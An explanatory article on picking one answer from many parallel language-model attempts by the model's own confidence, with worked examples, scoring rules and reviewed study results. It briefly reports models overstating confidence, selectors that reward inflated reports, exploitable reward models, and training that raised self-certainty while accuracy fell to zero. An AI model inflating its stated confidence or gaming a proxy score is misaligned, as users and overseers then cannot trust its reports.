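# Selecting among parallel AI attempts by their own confidence

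## Choosing one answer from many attempts, and what a confidence report adds

Best-of-n selection is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model by running it n times on the same question and keeping one result. The runs can produce different answers because the model generates text by sampling: at each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Here, an attempt is one such run, made without access to the others, and the selector is the rule that picks which attempt to keep.

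A selector can run tests if the answers are computer programs. It can also score answers with a reward model, a second model trained for that purpose, or take a vote and keep the most common answer. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, describe the drawbacks of reward models and voting. Reward models take a lot of computation, are often as large as the model whose answers they score, and have weaknesses that a model can exploit for high scores. Voting needs answers that match as strings of text, so it fails on open-ended tasks such as essays. Their alternative keeps the attempt whose token probabilities show the most certainty, which requires no second model and almost no extra computation. Another method has the model write the probability that each answer is right, and keeps the attempt with the highest probability.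 Both methods select by the model's own confidence, and people use them mostly when nothing else can check the answer.

### Coverage and selected accuracy

Coverage is the chance that at least one of the n attempts is right (pass@n in much of the literature). Selected accuracy is the chance that the attempt the selector keeps is right. If each attempt at a question is right with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 100% as n grows for any p above zero. Selected accuracy cannot exceed coverage. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between them the generation-verification gap, which closes only if the selector picks a right answer whenever there is one.

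The gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, and the accuracy of the selected answers can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 10,000 times on each of 128 competition-style maths problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, accuracy with the two common selectors they tried, majority voting and reward models, rose by less than one percentage point; the largest gain was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly notes that more samples make a useful candidate more likely to appear without making it easier to recognise.

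The coverage formula holds for a single question, and applying it to the average solve rate over many questions gives an estimate that is far too high. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this for the same model and problem set. The model's average solve rate is 27%, which would give 96% coverage at ten attempts if every problem were equally hard. Using each problem's actual solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and a tenth attempt at those is as unlikely to succeed as the first.

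### With a perfect checker, guessing is free

In some fields, a program can determine which answers are right and discard the rest. The clearest example is Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes the usual practice in Lean as generating many proof attempts per theorem to find at least one that succeeds.

When a checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, one more attempt raises the chance of success by its own chance of being right multiplied by the chance that all the other attempts fail. That gain may be tiny but is never negative, so, computing costs aside, even a wild guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making, while an attempt that abstains adds nothing. Stating doubt adds nothing either, because the checker gives the same verdict on an answer whether it comes with 30% confidence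 or 90%. Using the projects' own test suites as the checker, Brown and colleagues raised the share of a set of real software bugs that a model fixed from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

School exams with no penalty for wrong answers work the same way, and so do most tests of language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that when a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. But if a wrong answer loses L points, an answer is worth giving only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is one half when L is 1 and three quarters when L is 3. A perfect checker in effect sets L to zero, because no wrong answer gets past it.

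Most checkers are not perfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the bug-fixing problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Iyengar shows that when a checker accepts some wrong answers, success levels off at the fraction of accepted answers that are right, no matter how many attempts are made. If accepting a wrong answer does real damage, extra attempts can do more harm than good. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this case and finds that the best number of attempts is three or fewer, even when computing is free. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the best number is zero for almost all the language models considered.

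### Without a checker: a worked example

The selector can choose only one attempt, so without any checker it may choose a wrong attempt over a right one.

Four independent attempts go at a question that nothing can check. Each attempt is strong with probability 1/4, in which case it has a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise weak, with a 30% chance. (Strong might mean that the run hit on a good approach early.) A selector that picks at random is right with probability

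1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.3 = 0.45.

Running the model four times has gained nothing over running it once.

Now suppose each attempt honestly reports its own chance, 90% or 30%, and the selector keeps the highest report, breaking ties at random. At least one of the four is strong with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, about 68%. The kept attempt is then right 90% of the time. In the remaining 32% of cases all four are weak and the kept one is right 30% of the time. Altogether:

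0.684 × 0.9 + 0.316 × 0.3 ≈ 0.71.

A perfect checker would do better still, failing only when all four attempts are wrong, for a success rate of 1 − 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.91. The answers are identical in the three cases, and only the selector's information about them differs. Honest reports provide 26 of the 46 percentage points that a perfect checker would gain over a random pick.

Confidence reports help mostly by keeping the selector from picking a weak attempt when a strong one is available. When exactly one of the four attempts is strong, a random pick is weak three times out of four and is right only 45% of the time. With honest reports, the selector picks the strong attempt and is right 90% of the time. The reports don't help it choose between weak attempts, and about 15 of the 20 points still missing at the end come from cases where all four are weak. In those cases there is a 76% chance that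 at least one attempt is right, but all four report the same 30% confidence, so the selector has to guess.

More attempts help, up to a point:

| Attempts | Random pick | Most confident, honest reports | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 45% | 56% | 70% |
| 4 | 45% | 71% | 91% |
| 16 | 45% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The middle column can never pass 90%, because that is how often a strong attempt is right. Iyengar proves more generally that, as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of keeping the top-scoring candidate converges on the accuracy of answers at the very top of the scale. The method's accuracy therefore depends heavily on what kind of answer gets the highest scores and whether those scores are warranted.

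Selection works less well when weak attempts abstain than when they answer and report low confidence. With a perfect checker, abstaining cuts success from 91% to 64%. Without a checker, a selector choosing among the remaining attempts is right about 62% of the time and has no answer 32% of the time. That is better than a random pick but worse than the 71% from graded reports, which keep a weak answer available for when there is nothing better. If wrong answers are harmful enough, giving no answer may be the right choice, but the user can make that choice from the report, for example by rejecting an answer marked 30%.

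The example makes the favorable assumptions that the attempts are independent and that each has access to its own chance of being right. Real gains are smaller. On a set of trivia questions with 16 attempts each, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that choosing the most confident attempt gave 77.75% accuracy, compared with 78.59% for a majority vote and 87.19% for perfect selection. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found no way of weighting votes by confidence that reliably beat a plain majority.

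### Measuring whether a report is any good

It is odd to speak of an answer's chance of being right, because once an attempt has produced the answer, it is either right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the probability belongs to a predictor with limited information or computing power, which can be uncertain about something already fixed. Such probabilities have to be tested across many answers.

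Confidence reports are calibrated if answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, those given 30% are right 30% of the time, and so on. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

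A selector needs more than calibrated confidence reports. It also needs within-question ranking, meaning that right attempts at a question get higher confidence than wrong attempts at the same question. Suppose all four attempts in the example report 45%. Attempts in general are right 45% of the time, so these reports are perfectly calibrated, but the selector can only pick at random because they are all the same. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) measures within-question ranking by taking every pair of responses to the same question in which exactly one is right, and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence. With honest reports in the four-attempt example, the right one has higher confidence in 48% of such pairs, the wrong one has higher confidence in 2%, and the other 50% are ties.

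A different tool is needed if you want to pay for honest reports one at a time instead of auditing a thousand of them afterwards. A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is in. It is proper if an honest statement gives the best expected score. The standard one is the Brier score, (q − c)², where q is the report and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It is a penalty, so lower is better, and a payment scheme would use its negative. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

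p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is smallest, at zero, when q = p, and the second does not depend on the report. For an attempt with a 30% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the reported confidence is 30% and 0.57 if it is 90%.

Squaring the distance between q and c matters because a penalty equal to the plain distance would reward exaggeration. A weak attempt would do best by reporting 0% and a strong one by reporting 100%. The Brier score also rewards reports that separate strong attempts from weak ones, which calibration doesn't measure. One honest report of 90% and three of 30% average a penalty of 0.18, while four reports of 45%, equally well calibrated, average about 0.25.

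Selection by confidence, however, only compares each reported number with the other three. Unlike a proper scoring rule, it doesn't compare the number with the actual outcome, which isn't available to the selector.

### Four attempts, one policy

The four attempts are closer to one decision maker with a bad memory than to four contestants. In decision theory, imperfect recall means that a decision maker loses information it once had. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, but when he reaches an exit he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second. He cannot plan to carry on at the first and turn at the second, because whatever he decides applies at both. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an older reading of the same mathematics,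 due to Isbell in 1957, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests but cannot communicate. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, extend this to software: many running copies of one program can be treated as a single agent whose copies lack each other's information. Parallel attempts fit that description well because they come from the same model with the same prompt, none has access to what the others found, and none can tell whether it is the only strong one. So no policy can have one weak attempt report 90% while the other weak ones stay honest. If the model tends to overstate its confidence, every attempt shares that tendency, though sampling adds some noise. Piccione and Rubinstein thought that a plan which looks best in advance can look wrong to the driver once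 he is at an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the two moments do differ, but that there is no paradox.

### Useful doubt and inflated confidence

Selecting the most confident attempt makes honest doubt useful in the four-attempt example, because a weak attempt that reports 30% loses to a strong one that reports 90%. This benefit depends on the reports separating right attempts from wrong ones on the same question, which real models may or may not do. The rule also rewards inflation, meaning more confidence than the chance of being right warrants, because a higher report makes an attempt more likely to be selected. But if the weak attempts also report 90%, every report is the same and selected accuracy drops from 71% back to 45%.

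## What an attempt reports: stated confidence and confidence computed from token probabilities

"Confidence" can mean either what a model states with its answer or what a program computes from the model's token probabilities, and the two respond to different things.

### Asking for a number

Damani and colleagues use a typical format for stated confidence. The prompt tells the model to reason about the question, give a final answer, analyse how sure it can be of that answer, and finish by giving its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, each in its own labelled field. A longer version also tells the model to be specific in its analysis, to point out steps that could be wrong or ambiguous, and to mention approaches that might lead to a different answer, but not to try to repair the solution. Because the number comes last, it can depend on everything before it, including the answer.

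A model generates its stated confidence by sampling tokens, like the rest of its text, so the same answer can get different numbers on different runs. Damani and colleagues trained a model to state its chance of being right, then sampled several analyses of the same answer. The stated confidences mostly varied little, and averaging them improved calibration modestly.

Writing out the doubts improves calibration somewhat. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, that model's expected calibration error was 0.03 with the analysis and 0.09 without it. The analysis also increased the length of each response from 113 tokens to 249. In a model trained only to answer correctly, adding the analysis lowered the error from 0.37 to 0.34, and the model remained badly overconfident even though it listed reasons for doubt.

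A model's stated confidence sometimes carries almost no information. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models to rate their answers to hard multiple-choice questions from 0 to 100. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave more than 98% of its answers a rating of 100, although none of the four models got half of the questions right.

### Asking whether the answer is true

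*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a variant that takes confidence from a token probability instead of a number the model writes. After the model answers the question, a second prompt gives it the question, its answer, and the text "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False". The confidence score, known as P(True), is the probability of option A as the next token.

P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding twenty examples improved it. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them also helped, though less with programming and maths word problems than with short factual answers. With this second method, an attempt's confidence depends on what the other runs produced, so the score works partly like a vote.

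In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) computes a model's confidence from the probabilities of "True" and "False". A model's vocabulary can contain several tokens for the same word, with and without a leading space or capital letters, so Phalod adds up the probabilities of all variants of "True" (T) and of "False" (F), and takes T/(T + F). Phalod then compares this with a score based on the probability of the answer's own tokens, by counting how often each method scores a right answer above a wrong one. The two answers in each pair come from different questions, so the comparison doesn't measure how well either method ranks attempts at the same question.

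The results depend heavily on the model and the task. For Qwen-7B, an open model from Alibaba, P(True) raised the share of correctly ordered pairs on a set of science questions from 56% to 89%. For TinyLlama, a much smaller model, it lowered the share from 56% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For another small model, Qwen-1.5B, changing only the wording of the second prompt raised the TruthfulQA figure from 55% to 62%.

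### Average log-probability and entropy

Computed scores need no extra prompt, because they summarise the probabilities from which the model drew its tokens.

The simplest summary uses only the tokens that the model actually drew. If the prompt is x and the response consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ, then

average log-probability = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁).

A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has an average log probability of (−0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223)/3 ≈ −0.34. Values closer to zero mean more confidence. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps the score from favouring short responses, since each extra token lowers the sum. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, is e raised to the negative of this average, here about 1.41. Lower perplexity means more confidence, and it ranks attempts in the same order as the average.

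The confidence score also depends on which tokens are averaged. Damani and colleagues tried averaging the probabilities of only the final answer's tokens and got a calibration error of 0.36 on HotpotQA. The model had usually reached an answer during its reasoning and was only copying it into the answer field, so it gave those tokens probabilities close to 1 even when the answer was wrong. Across different HotpotQA questions, the score still ranked right answers above wrong ones in 72% of pairs, the best result of any method they tried, but on maths the figure was only 52%.

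Entropy takes in the whole vocabulary of V tokens instead of only the token drawn. At one position it is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability of token j. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, when all tokens are equally likely. The confidence score is the negative of H, averaged over positions. Kang and colleagues also tried the sum of squared probabilities, Σⱼ pⱼ², which rises in the same way as one token takes over.

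### Self-certainty

Self-certainty, the score that Kang and colleagues recommend, measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform:

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · p(j | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)).

The inner sum runs over all V tokens in the vocabulary and the outer one over the n positions in the response. If every token has probability 1/V, each logarithm is log 1 = 0 and the score is zero. The score has no upper limit, so it isn't a probability and, as it stands, can't be calibrated and can only be used to rank attempts.

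A vocabulary of four tokens shows how the score behaves at a single position, using natural logarithms:

| Next-token probabilities | Log of top probability | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001, 0.0001 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 4.10 |

From the first row to the second, the model becomes more confident in its top choice, and all three measures reflect this. From the second row to the third, the top probability stays the same and entropy barely changes, but self-certainty doubles. The two tokens with probability 0.0001 contribute 3.91 of the 4.10 self-certainty, although the model would sample one of them only twice in 10,000 draws.

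The reason is that the two measures weight tokens differently. Entropy weights each token's log probability by the token's probability, so very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing. Self-certainty gives every token the same weight, 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, nearly all of the weight falls on tokens that have almost no chance of appearing next, so the score mostly reflects how low the model's probabilities for those tokens are.

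Unlikely tokens seem to carry useful information. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a shortened version of the score, −(1/K) Σⱼ log pⱼ over the K = 20 most likely tokens. This drops the rest of the vocabulary but still counts the twentieth most likely token as much as the first. Across five models, it gave the right attempt the higher score in about 62% of pairs from the same question, compared with 53% for entropy and for the log of the top probability. The gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens did as well as self-certainty.

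Kang and colleagues report two other advantages of self-certainty. It mostly didn't rise with the length of the response, while the other scores they plotted tended to. It also gave low scores to responses that never reached an answer, whereas perplexity gave them high confidence. Many of these responses had got stuck repeating themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict, so its tokens have high probabilities. Kang and colleagues warn that some samples still get "spuriously high confidence scores".

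### Reasoning or fluency

An average over a whole response includes much that has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation get higher certainty than ordinary words in every model they tested. Later pieces of a word also get higher certainty than its first piece, because the beginning of a word makes the rest easier to predict. An attempt that writes out more algebra can therefore outscore one that explains the same solution in prose. The scores also reflect how hard the question is, which doesn't help in choosing between attempts at the same question. They contain little information about a particular attempt, and it is mostly near the end of the response. Over the opening stretch, the scores separate right attempts from wrong ones barely better than chance.

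Kang and colleagues argue that self-certainty responds to the reasoning because an early mistake lowers the model's certainty in later steps, even if those steps contain no errors of their own. They illustrate this with two solutions of a quadratic equation. If they are right, the score should get much worse at picking attempts when the later steps are scored without the earlier ones.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, ran this test. They generated ten attempts per question with three small open models (Qwen, Llama and Phi) on five sets of maths, science and logic questions. They then left the answers alone and changed only how they computed the scores, using self-certainty, average log-probability and entropy:

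- Masking: they scored each reasoning step with only the question and that step visible, and in a harsher version they hid the question too.
- A smaller scorer: a model with half a billion parameters, too weak to follow much of the reasoning, supplied the token probabilities.
- Shuffling: they put the reasoning steps in random order before scoring.
- Paraphrasing and truncation: they had another model reword each step separately, or cut off the later part of the response.

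The paper reports that selection accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, and concludes that the scores mostly track how fluent each sentence is.

Some figures in the paper's text do not match its tables. Phi loses about seven points under masking according to the text, but in the table Phi loses 0.2 and Llama 2.3. Qwen's loss with the smaller scorer is 0.7 points in the text and five in the table. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, is 36% in the main tables but above 96% in the appendix, which is far more plausible for that model. The appendix tables are consistent with one another, so they are the better guide. Averaged over the three scores, they show a loss of about 1.2 points from shuffling and 1.6 from the smaller scorer, but they have no matching figures for masking.

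These losses should be judged against the selector's gain over a random pick. If that gain is only a few points, losing one or two of them is a lot. Kim and Kim report random-pick accuracy only once, as 23.9% for Phi on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Self-certainty reaches 29.3% there with the steps in order and 26.8% with the steps shuffled, so shuffling removes about half the gain. Yet the smaller scorer gets 31.3%. Both of these last two scores differ from the in-order score by only four or five answers, too few to draw conclusions from.

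The paraphrasing and truncation tests are even weaker. Kim and Kim ran them only with Qwen on MATH-500, where selecting by any of the three scores already gives a right answer more than 95% of the time. When nearly every attempt is right, even a useless selector scores well. That may be why truncation seemed harmless in this test even though Zhou and colleagues found almost no signal in the early part of a response.

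The smaller scorer is the most informative test. Its token probabilities are computed by a different model from the finished text, so they don't measure the larger model's own confidence. If they select attempts nearly as well as the larger model's score does, then much of the useful information in that score comes from the wording.

Kim and Kim propose a contrastive score to isolate the rest. They compute the ordinary score R and the masked score R̂, in which each step stands alone, and subtract part of one from the other:

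R − 0.5 · R̂.

Whatever makes a sentence easy to predict in isolation should largely cancel, leaving the part that depends on the steps before it. The idea is sensible, but the results are disappointing. The text says that the contrastive score beats self-certainty by 39.11% to 38.72% and suffers more when the reasoning is disrupted. Averages over the five question sets in the paper's own comparison table go the other way:

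| Score | Steps in order | Steps shuffled | Smaller scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 58.57% | 57.25% | 56.22% |
| Contrastive | 57.92% | 56.93% | 56.15% |

When the steps are in order, the contrastive score performs worse than self-certainty on all five sets. Its performance also drops less than self-certainty's when the steps are shuffled or the smaller model does the scoring, whereas a score that depends on the reasoning should drop more.

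### Do models act on an internal sense of confidence?

Even if an average over thousands of tokens mostly reflects fluency, a model may still contain usable information about how likely it is to be right. One way to test this is to check whether that information affects the model's behavior.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a thousand factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability GPT-4o assigned to the option it chose, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, and its earlier confidence predicted when it would do so. An increase of ten percentage points in confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely, an effect roughly ten times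 that of question difficulty or topic.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, they intervened on the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, the numbers that pass between its layers. They took the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added or subtracted it while the model answered. The abstention rate was 28% without intervention, rose to 66.5% when they shifted the activations towards low confidence, and fell to 7.0% when they shifted them towards high confidence. The test is partly circular, because they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction they added was already partly a direction away from abstaining.

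These findings are compatible with those of Kim and Kim, because they concern the probability of a single answer token, while Kim and Kim's concern an average over a long text. So a poor score for a whole response doesn't prove that the model lacks better information internally.

Stated confidence reflects more than the fluency of an answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traces it inside several models and finds that they form an assessment while answering, store it at the position just after the answer, and retrieve it when prompted for a rating. This stored assessment explains much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't.

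Stated confidence may reflect a model's willingness to give an answer rather than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran had models answer and rate their confidence, and only afterwards let them choose between showing the answer to a user and replacing it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 16 points in the share of correctly ordered pairs. Answer-token probabilities predicted both about equally well. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with those probabilities, the remainder still predicted the choice in models that answer without reasoning first, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

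On this evidence, a model that states high confidence tends to stand by its answer, which is related to being right but isn't the same. The comparison with token probabilities is less clear for models that reason before answering. Their stated confidence still matched whether they later stood by an answer more closely than whether it was correct, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better than answer-token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. After long reasoning, the probability of one answer token captures little of the model's uncertainty.

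A model may stand by an answer without weighing the consequences of an error. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 and found that models abstained hardly any more often as the penalty rose, even though their stated confidence was informative. If a right answer earns 1 point, a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Models responded better when Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave them the confidence threshold directly, so that they didn't have to derive it from a penalty. Even then, Gemma 3 barely responded until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the one that worked best.

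### Statements and measurements

A stated confidence of 90% is a claim about the world that can be false. The model could have written 30% after the same reasoning and answer without changing anything else in the response. A self-certainty of 2.08 is computed from token probabilities, much as a word count is computed from a text. Anyone with the same prompt, response and model weights (the numbers that training sets) can recompute it and get the same result, apart from rounding. Because the score is computed rather than stated, it can't be a lie, but a reader can still be wrong to infer from it that the answer is probably right.

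P(True) falls between stated confidence and confidence computed from token probabilities. A program measures it, but it reflects the model's tendency to endorse its own answer, so a model that endorses everything it writes will get high scores for every answer.

Changing one or two tokens is enough to raise a stated confidence. A computed score rises only if the rest of the text changes, for example to include more digits and more predictable sentences, or if the model's weights change. Training can change both the text and the weights, and the score can then stop tracking accuracy. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), two small models were trained to maximise self-certainty, which rose steadily while their accuracy on a maths test fell to zero.

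## How often the most confident attempt is right

To judge a selector, compare its accuracy with the accuracy of a random pick from the same attempts and with coverage. The share of the gap it closes is

(selected accuracy − random pick) / (coverage − random pick).

A selector can be scored by how much of the accuracy gap between a random pick and a perfect checker it closes. A selector that favours wrong attempts scores below zero. In the four-attempt example, choosing by honest confidence reports closes 57% of the gap. Real models mostly do worse, and some of the newer ones score below zero.

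### Self-certainty on questions with one answer

The most favourable results come from Kang and colleagues. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, up to 64 times per question on three sets of maths problems and on CRUXEval, where the task is to predict what a short Python program outputs. They discarded attempts from which they could not extract an answer. Their baseline takes the first remaining answer, which amounts to picking one of the remaining answers at random.

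| Questions | n | First answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64 | 82.08% | 88.90% | 90.99% | 90.95% |
| MATH | 64 | 49.09% | 56.70% | 63.40% | 64.10% |
| CRUXEval | 64 | 42.93% | 45.83% | 50.42% | 50.85% |
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.66% | 22.01% | 26.25% | 26.69% |

On all four sets, choosing the most self-certain attempt does better than a random pick, by between 3 and 8 points, but worse than a plain majority vote. On MATH, a set of competition problems, choosing by self-certainty scores 7.6 points higher than taking the first answer, and majority voting scores 14.3 points higher.

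Most of the benefit comes from the first 8 attempts. Selecting by self-certainty gets 54.6% on MATH with 8 attempts, and increasing the number to 64 adds only about two points, compared with almost five for the majority vote.

Kang and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, a version of Llama-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, on the middle difficulty level of MATH. They ran this experiment only once. With 64 attempts, the first answer was right 81.4% of the time, the most self-certain one 84.1%, and the majority answer 87.6%.

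### Combining confidence with votes

Kang and colleagues' rank-weighted vote, which they base on a voting system called the Borda count, tries to use both kinds of information. It sorts the n attempts by self-certainty, and the attempt in place r casts

(n − r + 1)ᵖ

votes for its answer. If p is zero, every attempt casts one vote and the rule is a plain majority vote. As p grows, the top attempt outweighs the rest and the rule turns into picking the most confident attempt.

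Suppose six attempts give the answers A, B, B, C, C and C, in order from most to least confident. Choosing by confidence alone gives A, and majority voting gives C. With p = 1, the attempts count as 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so A gets 6, B gets 9 and C gets 6. B wins because it is fairly common and the attempts that gave it were fairly confident.

The improvement over a majority vote is small. With p = 1.2, the value used in the table, accuracy rises by 0.7 points on MATH and not at all on GSM8K. Kang and colleagues tried several values of p on these same questions, so the 0.7 slightly overstates the gain. Giving confidence more weight, with p = 2, lowers accuracy on MATH to 60.0%, below the majority vote. The best p rose from about 0.5 with 8 attempts to 1.2 with 64.

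Using ranks avoids the difficulty of combining raw scores sensibly. In one example from Kang and colleagues, a correct attempt at a shopping problem scores 17.81 and a wrong one 17.13. If scores differ by only a few percent, adding up the scores for each answer is almost the same as counting the attempts that gave it. Summing gets 63.5% on MATH, compared with 63.4% for counting.

Choosing the answer whose attempts have the highest average self-certainty gets 46.9% of MATH problems right with 8 attempts and 32.9% with 64. Both results are worse than a random pick, and with 64 attempts the method does almost 24 points worse than taking the most self-certain attempt.

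This happens because rare answers have extreme averages. Suppose 32 of 64 attempts give the right answer, the other 32 each give a different wrong answer, and the scores are pure noise. The top-scoring attempt is right half the time, because half of the attempts are right. But the right answer's average is taken over 32 scores, so it is close to the middle of the range. Each wrong answer's average is a single score that could be anywhere in the range, and at least one of the 32 will almost certainly be above the middle. Choosing the answer with the highest average therefore nearly always picks a wrong one. Real scores carry some information, so accuracy falls to 32.9% rather than zero. More attempts lower accuracy because they add more one-off answers.

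This also partly explains why taking the single most confident attempt works. An answer that many attempts share has more chances to receive the top score, so this method has some of the benefit of a vote.

### Newer models

Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with stronger models and harder questions in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*. They generated 256 attempts per question, drew 64 at random and kept the most confident, repeating the draw and selection ten times. The questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), the 2025 HMMT (a mathematics tournament) and GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS is OpenAI's family of open models.

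| Questions | Model | Random pick | Highest average confidence | Late minus early confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 65.7% | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-20B | 80.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 47.8% | 54.9% | 54.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Next 80B | 55.3% | 53.2% | 58.7% |
| HMMT | GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
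| HMMT | Qwen3-Next 80B | 52.6% | 45.3% | 52.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS-20B | 71.8% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-Next 80B | 60.5% | 57.8% | – |

In seven of the eight rows, keeping the most confident of 64 attempts does worse than picking one at random, which is equivalent on average to running the model once. Four of the seven losses are about two points or less, which is hard to tell from noise. The two HMMT losses, of 8.5 and 7.3 points, are well outside the reported error of about 3 points. That error comes from redrawing attempts at the same questions, so it does not measure how much the result would change with other questions.

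Kong and colleagues call their confidence score self-certainty, but they compute it from only the five most likely tokens at each position, leaving out the unlikely tokens that dominate the original score. The table therefore doesn't prove that the original score would fail on these models. Kong and colleagues use the shorter version because commercial services typically reveal only the top 20 probabilities.

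Scoring only the last 20% of tokens in each response still gave poor results. Accuracy fell to 61.9% for GPT-OSS-120B on LiveCodeBench and was 69.3% for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT.

The last column of the table shows the rule that Kong and colleagues propose instead. They take the average confidence over the last 20% of the reasoning and subtract three times the average over an equally long stretch near the start (skipping the first 5%, where all the attempts look alike). The idea is that a good attempt at a hard problem begins by considering several approaches, which lowers its confidence, and then settles on one. This rule beats a random pick by about two points on average. It does better in six of the seven rows where they report it and falls 0.6 points short in the other. Their claim of consistent gains over every baseline on every dataset is true only if you take the best of their four variants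 in each row, rather than the recommended one shown in the table.

The change mattered most on problems of medium difficulty. Kong and colleagues split LiveCodeBench into three equal parts by how often GPT-OSS-120B solved each problem:

| Selector | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average confidence | 100.0% | 74.9% | 13.4% |
| Late minus early confidence | 99.1% | 88.6% | 17.2% |

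A selector is likely to matter on problems where some attempts are right and others are wrong. If nearly all attempts are right, or nearly all are wrong, it makes little difference which one the selector keeps.

Adding more attempts can also lower the accuracy of the most confident one. For GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, that accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply as the number of attempts approached 128. Kang and colleagues had found steady improvement up to 64 attempts, which they presented as a main advantage of self-certainty over other scores.

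### Code

Selection by confidence should be most useful for programs, because two correct programs rarely match as text, so a majority vote is no better than a random pick. In these experiments, the researchers hide the tests from the selector and use them only to grade the program it chooses.

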